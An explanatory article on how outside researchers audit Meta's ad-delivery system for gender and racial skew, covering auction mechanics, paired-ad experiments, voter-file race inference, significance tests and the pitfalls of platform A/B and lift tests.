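# Pre-registration and open data in platform experiments: auditing a closed advertising system from outside

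## What can an outsider see of a closed advertising system?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells businesses the chance to show ads to its users, and its software picks which ad each user sees. The system is closed because the code, the prediction models and the records of who saw what stay inside the company. But almost anyone can open an advertising account, and researchers and journalists have used these accounts to run experiments in which they buy ads, vary one thing about them, and record whom the platform shows them to. Others act as users, real or simulated, and record what appears on the screen.

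The stakes are clearest with ads for jobs, homes and loans, where US law forbids several kinds of discrimination. An outside experiment can detect a platform steering such ads toward one group. But the researcher chooses the ads, pays for them and reads the results from a private dashboard, so sceptics have many reasons to doubt the findings. What can an outsider with an ad account and a modest budget establish about such a system, and what would make anyone else believe it? Most published experiments of this kind ran on Meta's platforms.

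### From the form to the screen

In a hypothetical case, a community college's marketing officer is placing a Facebook ad to get people to sign up for a bookkeeping course.

The officer first picks an objective. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), an early experimental study of how Facebook distributes ads, describes three families of objectives: awareness (as many showings as possible), consideration (clicks and other engagement) and conversion (sales that follow a click). The college wants people to click through to its course page.

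The advertiser next chooses who may see the ad, which is called targeting. The officer can select people by age, gender, location, language, interests or past behaviour, or upload a list of named people for Meta to match to accounts, which Meta calls a custom audience. According to Meta's white paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), advertisers of housing, jobs and credit cannot target by age or gender, and any area they choose must have a radius of at least 15 miles.

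The officer then sets a budget, say $20 for one day, and does not have to name a price for anything. Meta's *Bid Strategy*, a technical documentation page updated in June 2026, describes an option in which Meta bids automatically and looks for the cheapest results. An advertiser can instead cap the bid or state a desired cost per result, though Meta does not guarantee to stay within that cost.

Last, the officer supplies the creative (the image, text and link that make up the ad) and submits everything for review. Once Meta approves the ad, it joins the pool of ads eligible for a slot.

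When a user in the target audience scrolls toward an ad slot in the feed, Meta's system gathers the ads whose targeting includes that user, holds an auction among them, and shows the winner. Each showing of an ad is called an impression. Delivery is the platform's choice of which targeted users see the ad, and it results from many of these auctions. In a later experiment on Meta, each ad had a $20 budget and won about 1,500 auctions in a day.

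### How the auction picks a winner

The highest bid does not necessarily win. Meta describes the rule in words, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write it as a formula:

**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the desired action, here a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will take that action. Their product is the expected value of one impression to the advertiser. The quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational.

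Suppose the college bids $1.00 a click, a van-hire firm bids $2.00, and both ads have a quality score worth $0.005. For a user called Ana, the model predicts a 3% chance of a click on the college's ad and a 1% chance of a click on the van firm's. The college's total value is $1.00 × 0.03 + $0.005 = $0.035 and the van firm's is $2.00 × 0.01 + $0.005 = $0.025, so the college wins with half the bid.

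When Ben scrolls past, the model predicts a 1% chance that he will click on the course ad and a 2% chance that he will click on the van ad. The totals are $0.015 for the course and $0.045 for the van, so the van firm wins. Neither advertiser asked to reach Ana rather than Ben. If the model tends to predict more clicks on bookkeeping courses from women than from men, the college's audience will skew towards women even though the officer selected all genders.

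The real process is more complicated. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes a pacing multiplier, which adjusts an ad's total value so that the campaign does not spend its budget too early. Platforms also hold back ads from an advertiser that has just won the same user's attention, as Ali and colleagues note, and they document these adjustments poorly. Meta's engineers also write the formula differently. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues add an "advertiser bid" to a "quality bid". They define the advertiser bid as the value of an impression, so it presumably already includes the action rate, which would make the two versions agree.

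The more serious difficulty for an outsider is that Meta's own models set all three terms under automatic bidding and, as Imana and colleagues point out, the advertiser sees none of them. A bid cap limits only one term, and Meta warns that the bid is not the cost that will appear in the advertiser's reports. An outsider therefore knows the form of the formula but almost nothing about the values used in any given auction. Other platforms work similarly. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score as the basis for ranking.

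### What the advertiser gets back

While the ad runs, the officer can watch a nearly live report. Researchers usually collect the same figures through Meta's programming interface; Ali and colleagues did so every two minutes.

| | The advertiser sets | The report includes | The advertiser never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Objective, budget, schedule, optional caps | Total spend | The bid in each auction, the cost of each viewer |
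| People | Age, gender, location and interests, or an uploaded list | Impressions, reach and clicks, with breakdowns by age, gender and region | Who the individual viewers were, or their race |
| Competition | The creative | Nothing | Competing ads, predicted action rates |

Race is the missing information that has given researchers the most trouble. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a consultancy's review of how Meta carried out a legal settlement, Meta's user database has no race field, self-reported or inferred. When Meta needs a racial breakdown, it estimates one in bulk from surnames and postal areas, but advertisers do not get that estimate. Outside researchers have had to build audiences in which a viewer's region indicates their probable race.

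Two of the reported numbers, impressions and reach, are easy to confuse. Impressions count how many times an ad was shown, while reach counts the different people (strictly, the different accounts) who saw it at least once. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. The split is even by impressions but 100 to 1 by reach. Reach is the better measure of how many women heard of a job, and Ali and colleagues used it, but the settlement that Guidehouse reviewed defines its targets in impressions. Readers need to know which measure a study used, because the choice can reverse its result.

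All of these counts come from Meta, the company under study. An accreditation letter to Meta from the Media Rating Council (2025), an industry body, covers some of them, such as video plays on Facebook and Instagram. A business could also compare the reported clicks with arrivals on its own website, but academic testers often can't, because their ads lead to sites that other people run. Researchers can therefore compare one of Meta's counts with another quite well, but it is much harder for them to show that the counts are right.

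### Why targeting and delivery must stay apart

The first public worries were about targeting. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Advertisers choose whom to exclude, and a platform can remove the option from the form. In 2019, as part of settling several lawsuits, Facebook agreed to remove age, gender and ZIP-code targeting for housing, job and credit ads.

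Removing targeting options from the form does not address how the platform chooses who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues placed job ads with identical targeting and found that, in the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber work ads was 90% male and the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female. Until then, Facebook had responded to a US government lawsuit by saying there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part in discrimination. The researchers claimed this result only for their own ads, not for job ads in general.

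Skew is a difference between the makeup of the audience an ad reached and a stated baseline. The baseline has to be explicit because a lopsided audience alone does not show what caused the imbalance. The advertiser may have targeted women, the platform's model may have predicted that women would click more, or rival advertisers may have paid more to reach one group and priced a small budget out of the auctions for it. Ali and colleagues tested for that last effect by running the same ad with the same targeting at daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones.

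The causes call for different remedies, and in discrimination cases the defendant may also depend on the cause. Researchers try to separate the causes by running two ads under matched settings, with only one difference between the ads. Meta's tool for comparing ads is not a reliable substitute, because the platform may show each version to a different kind of person.

Meta accepts that ad delivery can be uneven even when targeting is neutral. Its white paper adds that some differences may look reasonable, for instance if younger people are more interested in certain jobs and click on those ads more. This is a fair point. An ad experiment can establish that a skew exists and that the advertiser did not ask for it, but not whether the skew is reasonable.

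### Who is doing the auditing

An audit compares what a system does with what someone expects of it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of algorithm auditors, sorts audits by who carries them out: the company's own staff (first-party), contractors (second-party), or people with no contractual tie to the company (third-party). *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a different, conventional meaning of "third-party": an ostensibly independent body that someone engages to do the audit. It notes that under this convention, investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits. The term can therefore cover a consultant the company pays but not a university lab working against the company's wishes.

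An outside audit is a test of a system by people who neither work for its owner nor depend on the owner's permission.

The recruitment software firm pymetrics funded an audit of its system by Christo Wilson, Alan Mislove and others, who examined its code and tested the system on deliberately biased data, which no outsider could have done. Several pymetrics employees were co-authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that many researchers in the field objected in an open letter when the firm advertised the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Mislove was also an author of the 2019 Facebook study, which needed nobody's permission. Since the same person can audit a system with the company's cooperation or from outside, readers need to know how each audit was arranged.

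An official reviewer may fall somewhere between the two. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the US Department of Justice consented. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta pays Guidehouse. The settlement required Meta to bring the audience of housing ads closer to the mix of people eligible to see them. For May to August 2024, Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's on all eight measures, to the last decimal place. But Guidehouse worked from aggregated data that Meta supplied, and it used synthetic data to examine the steps that needed individual records. The match is therefore good evidence that Meta calculated correctly, but much weaker evidence that the underlying counts were accurate. Guidehouse also received no data on what the ads cost, which the dashboard shows to anyone who buys a $20 ad.

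Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that each kind of audit gains access at the expense of credibility, or the reverse. Bogen co-authored the 2019 study as an outsider and later, while at Meta, co-authored the company's 2023 white paper.

### What would make the outsider believable

An independent result can still be false, and test ads are cheap. Ali and colleagues ran hundreds of ads for a little over $8,500. The 36 main comparisons by Imana and colleagues cost $1,440, at two ads per comparison and $20 per ad. A researcher looking for a scandal could run fifty pairs and report only the three most lopsided. An honest researcher can also report selectively without noticing, by switching from impressions to reach after seeing both, or by dropping a pair that behaved strangely.

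Pre-registration limits a researcher's freedom to choose hypotheses and analyses after seeing the data. Before collecting any data, the researcher files a time-stamped public record of the hypotheses, the design and the planned analysis. Readers can then check which results came from planned tests and which came from later exploration.

Open data addresses a different weakness. The report on an ad appears only in the account that paid for it, and nobody can rerun the original auctions against the same competitors. When researchers publish the counts, as both of these teams did, other people can at least repeat the analysis and find mistakes.

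## How can test ads isolate the platform's own choices?

Suppose the college's bookkeeping ad runs for a day and 65% of the people who see it are women, although the officer selected all genders. Meta's predictions, rival bids or who was online that day could each explain the result, and the officer's report would look the same in every case.

An outsider can still run a second ad under the same conditions and learn much more from the difference between the two audiences than from either audience alone.

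### Two ads, one difference

Ali and colleagues built their 2019 Facebook study on this idea, and most later audits have copied it. The paired-ad design goes roughly like this:

1. Pick one audience and aim both ads at it, with no restriction on the group under study.
2. Give both ads the same objective, budget, schedule and bidding option.
3. Make the ads differ in one respect, such as the picture or the employer, and predict which group each ad will reach more.
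4. Wait until the platform has approved both ads, then start them together.
5. After a set time, often 24 hours, compare the share of women (or of Black users, or of Democrats) in the two audiences.

Let *o* be the share of women among the targeted people who were online during the test. If the platform ignores the ads' content, both ads should reach an audience that is about *o* women. Nobody outside the platform knows *o*, but the two shares should be equal whatever its value. For example, if 60% of the people online were women, two audiences of 60% women would show no skew, while audiences of 65% and 45% would need an explanation.

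Both test ads had the same target audience and ran during the same hours, so neither targeting nor time of day can explain a difference in who saw them. Competing ads can't explain it either, because both test ads faced the same rivals for the same users with the same budget. Equal budgets matter because the budget alone changed the share of men in the audience by about ten percentage points in the 2019 study.

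Equal budgets do not guarantee equal strength in the auction, though. If Meta's model predicts that one ad will interest everybody less, that ad will lose more auctions, and if women cost more to reach, it will mostly lose the auctions for women. A gender gap could then appear even if the model predicted no difference between men and women. The budget experiment suggests that this effect is too small to produce a gap of seventy points, but it could matter when a gap is only three or four.

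The two ads may also bid against each other. Ali and colleagues kept repeated runs of an ad apart by uploading separate lists of a million random phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 numbers from each list. They then repeated some tests on all US adults and found equivalent skews. In their 2025 evaluation of Meta's balancing system, Imana and colleagues ran two identical ads, one with the system involved and one without, on separate audiences so that they would not compete. This meant the two ads no longer faced exactly the same competition, so the team repeated each test on three audiences.

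### Working out race from a map

Facebook's reports don't include race, but North Carolina's public voter records give each voter's name, address and race. An advertiser can upload a list of these voters as a custom audience.

Ali and colleagues used Facebook's reports of where an ad was shown to infer the race of the people who saw it. They uploaded a single audience of 400,000 white voters from the media markets around Wilmington and Raleigh and 400,000 Black voters from other markets, including Charlotte and Greensboro. When Facebook reported that an ad had reached someone in Charlotte, that person was almost certainly one of the Black voters on the list.

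Race and region now coincide, so if people around Charlotte like an ad more, whatever their race, the result will look like racial skew. Running the ads again with the regions swapped and averaging the two results corrects for this. Suppose one ad truly reaches an audience 4 points more Black than its partner does, and Charlotte adds another 3 points for local reasons. The measured gap is 7 points when the Black voters are from Charlotte and 1 point when the white voters are, which averages to the true 4.

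The 2019 study did this for housing ads. To measure the racial breakdown of its job ads, it used one larger audience without a swap, so its finding that taxi-driver ads reached an audience that was 75% Black might partly reflect differences between regions. The gender results do not have this weakness, because Facebook reported gender directly.

Several other errors creep in:

- **Account matching.** A platform finds accounts for only some of the people on a list, and the rate may differ by race. The 2025 evaluation used lists that were half Black and half white, yet with Meta's balancing system switched on the ads went, on average, to audiences that were 42% Black. Imana and colleagues attribute this to unequal matching. Paired ads draw on the same matched accounts, so the comparison survives, but nobody should judge a single ad against 50%.
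- **Travel and old addresses.** About 10% of deliveries in the 2019 study fell outside the chosen regions, and the team discarded them. (The first version of the paper wrongly gave 40–50%.) A Raleigh voter who is visiting Charlotte is harder to deal with, because that person stays in the count under the wrong race.
- **Missing regions.** LinkedIn withholds the location when an ad reaches two or fewer people in a county. In one set of LinkedIn tests this hid between 31% and 44% of the impressions.

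Only a few US states publish race in their voter files. Elsewhere an auditor would have to infer it from surnames and addresses, as Meta does, and such inferences are often wrong. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) show that, under their model, these errors can only reduce the skew measured in a paired test. If there is no skew, the errors affect both ads equally and cancel out, and if there is some, the mislabelled people dilute it.

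With one common cut-off, 47% of the North Carolina voters whom the method labelled Black were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. At those error rates, dilution would make a true gap of 6.5 points between two ads appear as a gap of about 2. Imana and colleagues propose a correction that uses the known error rates to estimate the original skew, but they tested it only on simulated ads.

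The reassuring half of this result also depends on the platform's choices tracking people's actual race. If the model responds to neighbourhood instead, the auditor's errors and the platform's choices have a common source, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### When is a gap more than chance?

Two audiences will never match exactly, even if the platform treats both ads alike. The usual test divides the observed gap by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

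**Z = (s1 − s2) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2))**

Here s1 and s2 are the group's shares of the two audiences, n1 and n2 are the audience sizes, and p is the group's share of both audiences combined. If Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, published counts that make a good example. In one LinkedIn test they advertised driving jobs at Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and at the pizza chain Domino's. They predicted that the Instacart ad would reach relatively more women. Leaving out the impressions whose county LinkedIn withheld, the counts were:

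| Ad | Women | Men | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | 232 | 194 | 426 | 54.5% |
| Domino's | 233 | 241 | 474 | 49.2% |

The gap is 5.3 points, in the predicted direction. Women account for 465 of the 900 impressions, so p = 0.517. The denominator is √(0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474)) = 0.0334, and Z = 0.0530 / 0.0334 = 1.59. If there were no skew, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time, so this test does not establish skew.

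The result does not show that there was no skew, either. With the same shares and twice the impressions, Z would have been 2.25, which is significant. With audiences of this size, the true gap must be about nine percentage points for a test to detect it four times out of five.

The formula also assumes independent observations, which is doubtful here because the counts are impressions, and one person may account for several. Counting people is better, although someone may still see both ads. Only the platform can check how often this happens.

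Researchers also choose different thresholds. The 2019 study required a Z of at least 2.576, which would occur by chance about 1% of the time. A later audit of education ads used 1.64, the 5% threshold for a test that looks for skew in only one direction. A one-directional test is legitimate if the team chose the direction before seeing the data, but without a pre-registration, readers have to trust that it did.

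### Pictures that only software could see

Ali and colleagues began testing the effect of ad content with two deliberately stereotyped ads, one about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics. The bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, and the cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% female.

They then reduced both ads to just the link and rebuilt them piece by piece. With only the link, the audiences were 48% and 40% male. Adding the text and headline changed little, but adding the picture restored the full skew.

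A picture might still matter in two ways. Facebook's software might classify the picture and predict who will like it, or it might start out neutral and learn from the first users who click. The paired design can't separate these two possibilities, because real users see the pictures too.

The team therefore looked for ads that software could tell apart but people could not. They took five pictures that they expected to interest men and five that they expected to interest women, and made each 98% transparent. On a white background these looked like blank squares, which the researchers confirmed by showing the ads to themselves. They had to use an awareness objective, because under the traffic objective Facebook increased the contrast until the pictures became visible. They ran the ten faint pictures alongside the ten originals and five truly blank images, with identical text and links.

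The audiences for the faint pictures skewed by gender just as those for the visible ones did. Among all US users, the "male" pictures reached audiences that were about 58% male, and the "female" pictures reached audiences that were about 44% male. The difference between the two faint sets had a Z-score above 10. Users can't have reacted differently to squares that looked the same, so automatic classification is by far the most likely explanation. In another test, the team swapped the pictures in the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads after six and a half hours. The gender balance reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not noticeably changed.

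The same paper then tested ads for eleven occupations, each with five different pictures, all aimed at the same audience at the same time. Besides the lumber and cashier results, janitor ads went to audiences over 65% female and over 75% Black. Differences between most of the 55 pairs of occupations remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Audiences for housing ads varied less, from 51% to 72% Black depending on the property.

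Later that year, the team used a related method to study political ads. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) first ran ordinary ads for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, with a neutral ad about voting as a control. They aimed all three at the same mix of registered Democrats and Republicans, using regions to infer party. Democrats made up almost 70% of the audience for the Sanders ad, under 40% for the Trump ad and 47% for the neutral one.

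The researchers ran three copies of a plain ad about registering to vote. Everyone who clicked landed on the same official information site, but when Facebook's software inspected the links, the researchers' server returned Trump's campaign page for one ad, Sanders's for another and a neutral page for the third. Delivery was still skewed, and reaching the same number of conservative users cost 1.5 times as much when the software had received Sanders's page as when it had received Trump's.

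Price differences also appeared with real campaign ads. Among users whom Facebook classed as conservative, a thousand impressions cost $15.39 for a Sanders ad and $10.98 for a Trump ad that ran at the same time from the same account. So a platform can steer an ad without refusing to show it to anyone, by charging more to reach some viewers so that the same budget reaches fewer of them.

In one surprising exception, Ali and colleagues found no significant skew when they targeted people who had donated to a campaign. They guessed that Facebook did not know enough about these users, but they could not test this.

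### Jobs with the same requirements

Meta could defend the 2019 job ad results by arguing that its software had merely found the most likely applicants. Lumberjacks and supermarket cashiers need different skills and experience, and US law lets employers prefer qualified people.

The 2021 job-ad audit set out to meet that defence. Imana and colleagues looked for pairs of real vacancies that asked for similar qualifications, at employers or in industries with very different shares of women:

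| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith, a car dealer (17.9% across the industry) | Reeds, a jeweller (62% across the industry) |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is presumably qualified to deliver groceries. If one of the driver ads reaches relatively more women than the other, qualifications are a poor explanation. A better one is that the platform has learned the existing makeup of the workforce. The argument is weaker for the sales jobs, because selling cars and jewellery may call for different experience.

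In February 2021 the team ran each pair of ads on three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn, spending $50 on each ad. LinkedIn did not report gender, so the team inferred it from counties, as others had inferred race from regions. The project cost close to $5,000.

On Facebook, all nine tests showed significant skew in the predicted direction. These ads used a conversion objective, which directs the platform to find people likely to act, so Facebook could have attributed the skew to the advertiser's instructions. The team therefore repeated the tests with an objective that only maximizes the number of viewers. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine tests still showed significant skew. An advertiser's choice of objective can evidently make skew worse, but it did not account for all of it.

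On LinkedIn, one of nine tests narrowly crossed the 5% significance threshold (Z = 2.15). Nine tests at that level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one such result when there is no skew, so this result is weak evidence of skew. Its direction is also unclear, because the paper calls it the opposite of what the team expected but then describes it as more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which the team did expect.

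The audit supports a comparison between the two platforms for the sales jobs, where Facebook's Z values were 11 or more. Skew on that scale would have been hard to miss on LinkedIn. The audit does not show that LinkedIn's delivery was neutral, because the LinkedIn audiences were small and the missing counties made them smaller.

### Colleges that recruit different students

US for-profit colleges have been accused of aiming their marketing at racial minorities, and their graduates often do poorly financially. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) asked whether Meta's system would steer for-profit colleges' ads toward Black users even if the colleges targeted everyone equally.

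The audit paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. For example, Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, was paired with Colorado State University, where 7% are. None of the six was very selective, and all offered online degrees, so distance from the campus should not have mattered much. The ads shared a headline and showed a logo or a campus without any people. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina, and each pair ran again with the regions swapped.

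In all six tests the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users, and in five the difference was significant. The exception was a swapped run of the pair with the smallest difference in enrolment. Each ad reached at least 1,500 people, enough to detect gaps of around three percentage points, and the team counted people instead of impressions. In these respects the study was stronger than the LinkedIn test.

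The researchers then replaced the plain ads with ones the colleges had used. For-profit colleges more often featured Black faces in their ads, and public colleges more often featured white faces, so the researchers chose pictures that followed this pattern. The gap for Strayer and Colorado State grew from 7 points in one of the plain tests to 11 points, and all three pairs showed significant skew. But the ads in each pair now differed in both the college and the face, so the larger gap partly reflects the colleges' choice of picture.

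A third set of tests paired ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser universities, all of which had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, with ads for other universities. Two of the three pairs showed significant skew. In one test, the audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

This comparison does not strictly isolate race, because the two colleges differ in reputation, alumni and past advertising as well as in the race of their students, and any of these might affect Meta's predictions. Imana and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, an unequal outcome is enough to require the platform to justify itself. Their experiment shows that Meta's system produced the unequal outcome when the advertiser had asked for an equal one, but not which signal the system used.

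The 2019 Facebook study, the 2021 job-ad audit and the 2024 education-ad audit all came with public delivery data, but none of the three papers mentions a pre-registration, so readers can't rule out that a team dropped some ad pairs. Repeated runs on fresh audiences greatly reduce this worry, because a team would have to discard many tests to get nine significant results out of nine by luck.

### Do the old results still hold?

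The job-ad experiments of 2019 and 2021 show how Facebook delivered ads before 2023, when Meta began to adjust the delivery of ads for housing, jobs and credit. The tests with paired school ads ran more recently, until April 2024, and Meta's adjustments did not cover education.

The newest evidence on Meta comes from the 2025 evaluation, in which Imana and colleagues ran ads for two public universities, an insurance product, a financial product, a hair product and golf, each to three audiences. Without Meta's adjustment, all 18 ads in the race tests differed from the baseline by more than 10 points. In the gender tests, 15 of 18 were within 5 points of the baseline. This suggests that racial skew persisted after the older studies, at least for ads that Meta did not adjust. However, the team had to estimate the baseline from the ads that Meta did adjust, which is less reliable than comparing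 two different ads directly.

By the time of the job-ad audit, the research group AlgorithmWatch had repeated the 2019 findings with European users. The campaign group Global Witness later paid to run real job ads on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording, in a test that is now several years old, and found that delivery varied by gender. In October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with a lawyer at a Dutch women's rights organisation, reported that the Netherlands' human rights institute had recently found gender discrimination in how Meta shows job ads.

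*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a US state agency's Google search ads for small-business support from April to November 2024. The agency wanted half its audience to be women, but Google's reports showed a consistent skew toward men.

This was a live campaign without paired ads, so it can't separate the effect of Google's predictions from that of rival bids or of who was searching for business advice. Google also labels some users' gender as "unknown", and Corpus and Koenecke warn that these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary. The voter-file method also leaves people out, since it covers only registered voters whom the platform can match to an account.

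## When is a platform's A/B test not a randomised experiment?

Paired ads measure who saw each ad. Advertisers, and many academics, more often want to know which ad works better. The college's marketing officer might wonder whether to sell the bookkeeping course as a new career or as a way for shop owners to save on an accountant. The platform's choice of viewers makes that question harder to answer, because a difference in clicks may come from who saw each ad rather than from the ads themselves.

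Meta and Google both offer A/B tests, which run two or more ads against each other and compare the results. Like a drug trial, an A/B test starts with a random step, but the platform then adds a non-random one. In the drug trial, chance alone decides who gets which pill, so a large difference in recovery must come from the pills.

### What Meta randomises

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's A/B testing procedure from inside the company. Meta assigns users at random to cell A or cell B. If ad A wins an auction for someone in cell B, Meta withholds it and shows the runner-up ad, so nobody sees both ads.

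Belonging to cell A only makes a person eligible to see ad A. The ad must still win an auction to be shown to that person, and it wins more often among people who Meta's model predicts will respond. Meta therefore selects likely responders to ad A from one cell and likely responders to ad B from the other. Because of this process, called divergent delivery, the two audiences may differ even though the cells contain the same mix of people.

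Suppose career changers click on 4% of the ads they see for the course and shop owners click on 1%, whichever ad it is. The two ads are equally good. Meta's model nevertheless expects them to appeal to different people, and delivers each of them 1,000 times like this:

| | Career changers | Their clicks | Shop owners | Their clicks | All clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New career" ad | 800 | 32 | 200 | 2 | 34 |
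| "Save on an accountant" ad | 300 | 12 | 700 | 7 | 19 |

The career ad seems to do almost 80% better, and the difference is significant by the usual test (Z = 2.1). Repeating the test with a bigger budget would only make the officer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Meta attaches a confidence figure to its A/B test results. In an example from Burtch and colleagues, one ad brings 20 conversions for $250 ($12.50 each) and the other brings 30 for $180 ($6.00 each). Meta simulates the test many times from counts like these and reports how often the winning ad has the lower cost per conversion. The figure accounts for chance but not for differences between the two ads' audiences.

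Running the same ad in both cells would be a poor check, because the model would probably select similar people for two identical ads. The audiences can diverge when the cells contain different ads, which A/B tests are meant to compare.

### When the better ad loses

Divergent delivery can even reverse the ranking of two ads. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants" and two ads, "Words" and "Numbers". Words is the better ad in both groups. In, say, extra responses per thousand viewers, it produces 12 among Poets, compared with 8 for Numbers, and 31 among Quants, compared with 29.

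The platform, however, delivers Words to an audience that is 42% Quants and Numbers to one that is 74% Quants. The averages are:

**Words: 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31 ≈ 20**

**Numbers: 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29 ≈ 24**

Numbers wins the test. If both audiences had been 57% Quants, Words would have won by 23 to 20.

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. An analyst can normally catch it by looking at each group separately, but an advertiser can't do that because Meta's report doesn't show who is a Poet. The model may not even be using a category that a person could name.

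The reversal requires a small difference between the ads, a large difference between the groups, and a weaker ad that goes disproportionately to the more responsive group. These conditions are not unusual, since two versions of an ad often differ only slightly in their effect. Braun and Schwartz also argue that a reversal is more likely in a test than in an ordinary campaign, where the platform could stop showing the weaker ad. During a test it has to keep showing that ad to someone, so it looks for people who will respond to almost any ad.

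Braun and Schwartz met the problem in 2018, when they helped the City of Detroit test recruitment ads on Facebook and Instagram. The test used twelve job ads, with two public-service announcements as controls. Over three weeks the ads reached 96,150 people aged 18 to 40 who lived near city hall. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about a domestic violence unit and 47.4% for ads about patrol officers, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Measured in impressions instead of people, the gap in the published counts is about ten points. The two controls also reached different audiences, 57.0% female for an announcement about school attendance and 50.8% female for one about a youth sports league.

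Braun and Schwartz's Detroit experiment demonstrates divergent delivery inside Meta's own testing tool, but it doesn't measure how badly this distorts a result, because they report who saw the ads and not how people responded. Their evidence for the distortion comes from invented audiences, such as the Poets and Quants, and from simulations. In the simulations, the distortion was greatest when some people were much more responsive than others and when different people preferred different ads. When everyone responded alike, divergent delivery didn't distort the result.

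### Why adding age and gender to a regression doesn't repair this

Meta reports results by age and gender, but controlling for both in a regression still does not compare like with like, for two reasons.

First, Meta's model selects people using much more than age and gender. Suppose half of the college's career changers are women, and so are half of the shop owners. Both audiences are then half female, so the regression has nothing to correct and the false gap of 34 clicks to 19 remains.

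Meta's own data show that this worry is realistic. Burtch and colleagues compared audiences on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as gender, age band and number of friends, and on the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarise each user. Across all the A/B tests they examined, 14% of the differences in ordinary characteristics were sizeable, compared with 24% of the differences in the 72 numbers, so an advertiser who checks only age and gender can underestimate the imbalance.

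The second reason is that the audience is itself a result of the treatment. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, write the attempted repair as

**Y = α + βD + γS + ε**

Here Y is the response, D is the ad a person was assigned to, S is a measure of delivery, and ε is everything else that affects the response. The researcher hopes that β is the effect of the ad with delivery held constant, but D changed S, which invalidates the comparison.

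Suppose Meta shows a bodybuilding-themed ad to very few women, all of them unusually keen on sport, and a plainer ad to women in general. A regression that holds gender constant will compare the keen women with average women and attribute the difference to the ad. Random assignment made the two cells alike overall, but the women who saw one ad still differ from the women who saw the other. Adjusting for gender can therefore leave the original error in place or introduce a new one.

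### What a lift test can show

Meta's other main tool, the lift test, compares showing an ad with not showing it. Meta randomly divides the audience into a test group, which can see the ad, and a control group, which cannot. The auction runs as usual for the control group, but if the ad wins, Meta removes it just before display and shows the next-best ad. Meta then compares conversions among everyone in the two groups, including people the ad would not have reached anyway.

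Both groups pass through the same selection, so the difference between them is a causal effect of the ad. That effect applies to the audience Meta chose, which may not resemble the audience the advertiser described. A shop that measures a 5% lift on Instagram can't assume the same lift from a poster.

Braun and Schwartz's objection to comparing two ads still applies when experimenters run a lift test on each ad and subtract one lift from the other. Each lift is sound for the people who would have seen that ad, but the two sets of people differ. The Detroit experiment used this arrangement, and its audiences still diverged.

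| Test | What it compares | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Lift test of one ad | People eligible for the ad and a random group from whom Meta withholds it | The ad's effect on the audience that Meta chose |
| A/B test of two ads | Responses from two audiences that Meta chose separately | How each ad performed with its own audience |
| Lift tests of two ads, then subtraction | Two lifts, each from a different audience | A mixture of the ads' effects and the audiences' responsiveness |

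Showing a public-service announcement in place of the withheld ad, as early researchers did, doesn't solve the problem because the delivery system treats the announcement as another ad and selects an audience for it.

### A common mistake in published research

Academics like A/B tests because they are cheap and because subjects behave naturally, since they don't know they are in a study. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, reviewed 133 published studies that used these tools. Most of the studies were wrongly described as randomised experiments, and most of the findings were wrongly described as causal. These errors had remained about as common over time, even though warnings about ad delivery go back to at least 2018.

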